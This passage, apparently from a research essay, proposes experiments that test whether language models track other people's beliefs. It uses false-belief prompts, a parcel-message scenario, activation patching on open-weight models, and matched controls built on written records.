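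Steele and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini tracks what a character believes. They told it that a character believed an object was one colour and that someone then painted it another. The model reported the new colour in 91% of cases when the character saw the repainting, and kept the old colour in 84% when the character didn't. The test used only 80 items, and none of the beliefs were the user's.

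Experimenters can test whether the model uses Priya's perspective unprompted by having it send her one message before she collects the parcel, either that the parcel is at the front desk or that the desk closes at five. She needs the location if she missed the move, but the closing time is more useful if she saw it. A model that always sends the location will be right half the time.

A model could also do well by sending the location whenever Priya was absent, much as most of Ackerman's models seem to have done in the game about who knows what. So in some versions, Omar should text her about the move while she is out, and the log should record whether she read the text. A model that tracks what she knows will send the closing time if she read the text and the location if she didn't, although she was absent in both cases.

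### Changing the holder inside the model

All of these tests change some words, so a complex enough rule about words could always fit the results. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep the prompt fixed and use activation patching to change only the model's internal representation of whose belief is at issue.

Prakash and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on Llama-3-70B. They swapped the model's internal labels for two characters and their objects while keeping the record attached to each drink unchanged. The model then used the swapped labels to retrieve the wrong record and named the other drink. When they did not hold the records fixed, the swap did not have this effect because the records changed along with the labels.

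One test is to insert the representation of "the user" while the model reads "Priya and James both believe that p. Does James believe that p?" This would change the represented holder of the belief from James to Priya, but the right answer is Yes for either person. If the model normally gets 85% of these questions right and the change lowers that to about 61%, the represented holder is causing the gap. The prompt includes both people's beliefs because, with only James's, the model might answer Undeterminable for lack of information about Priya, and accuracy would fall for a reason that doesn't bear on the question.

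The researchers would first have to find that representation. They could compare questions about Priya with questions about James across many unrelated claims, so that the part they transfer represents the person and not the answer. They would also have to insert it before the model retrieves its answer, since the opinions that Chen and colleagues traced had taken effect by then. Inserting a random component of the same size would show how much damage any change of that size does.

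The same swap should then be tried in the parcel story. If it changes how often the model confirms a false belief but not which message the model sends, the representation may be little more than a "user" label linked to a tendency to fact-check. If the swap also changes the inferred location and the choice of message to fit what the other person would need, the model is using a fuller representation of that person.

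### What each account predicts

A model could pass all of these tests with mechanisms that aren't specific to minds, so each test needs a control version about a written record. In the control for the crossed design, the prompt contains "My notes say that p" or "James's notes say that p", with matching versions that use Priya's name and a quotation from James. The model has to report what is in the notes. In the control for the parcel story, each person has an inventory sheet, and the log records whose sheet Omar updated after the move. The model has to decide whether a sheet needs correcting.

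| Test | Speaker account | Wording account | General-machinery account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder crossed with pronoun | Large holder effect, small pronoun effect | Large pronoun effect, small holder effect | Answers follow the holder, and any gap between Priya and James also appears for their notes |
| What the person saw | The answer follows what each person saw, whatever the pronoun | The answer follows cues such as the verb, the pronoun or order of mention | The answer follows what each person saw, and the model does equally well with outdated sheets |
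| Choosing a message | The message depends on what its recipient knows | The message stays the same or follows a cue such as absence | The message depends on what its recipient knows, and the model is equally good at spotting sheets that need correcting |
| Swapping the represented holder | The gap in accuracy, the inferred belief and the message all follow the new holder | No systematic change, because the words are the same | Answers follow the new holder, and the same swap works for the owner of a sheet |

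The speaker and general-machinery accounts make different predictions only if the speaker account also requires something specific to minds. If it does, the model should sometimes treat a person and a sheet differently.

Showing that two scores are equal takes more data than showing that they differ. With 500 items per test and accuracies around 85%, the 95% interval on the difference between a belief test and its twin is about 4.4 points either way, so a finding of "no difference" could miss a small advantage on the belief test.

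Researchers can run all of these experiments except the internal swap on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hu and colleagues warn that a developer may later train a closed model on the items researchers sent it, so that the model passes them without any change in how it works. It would be sensible to hold back half the prompts for later models and to run the full set on at least one open-weight model, whose weights stay the same.
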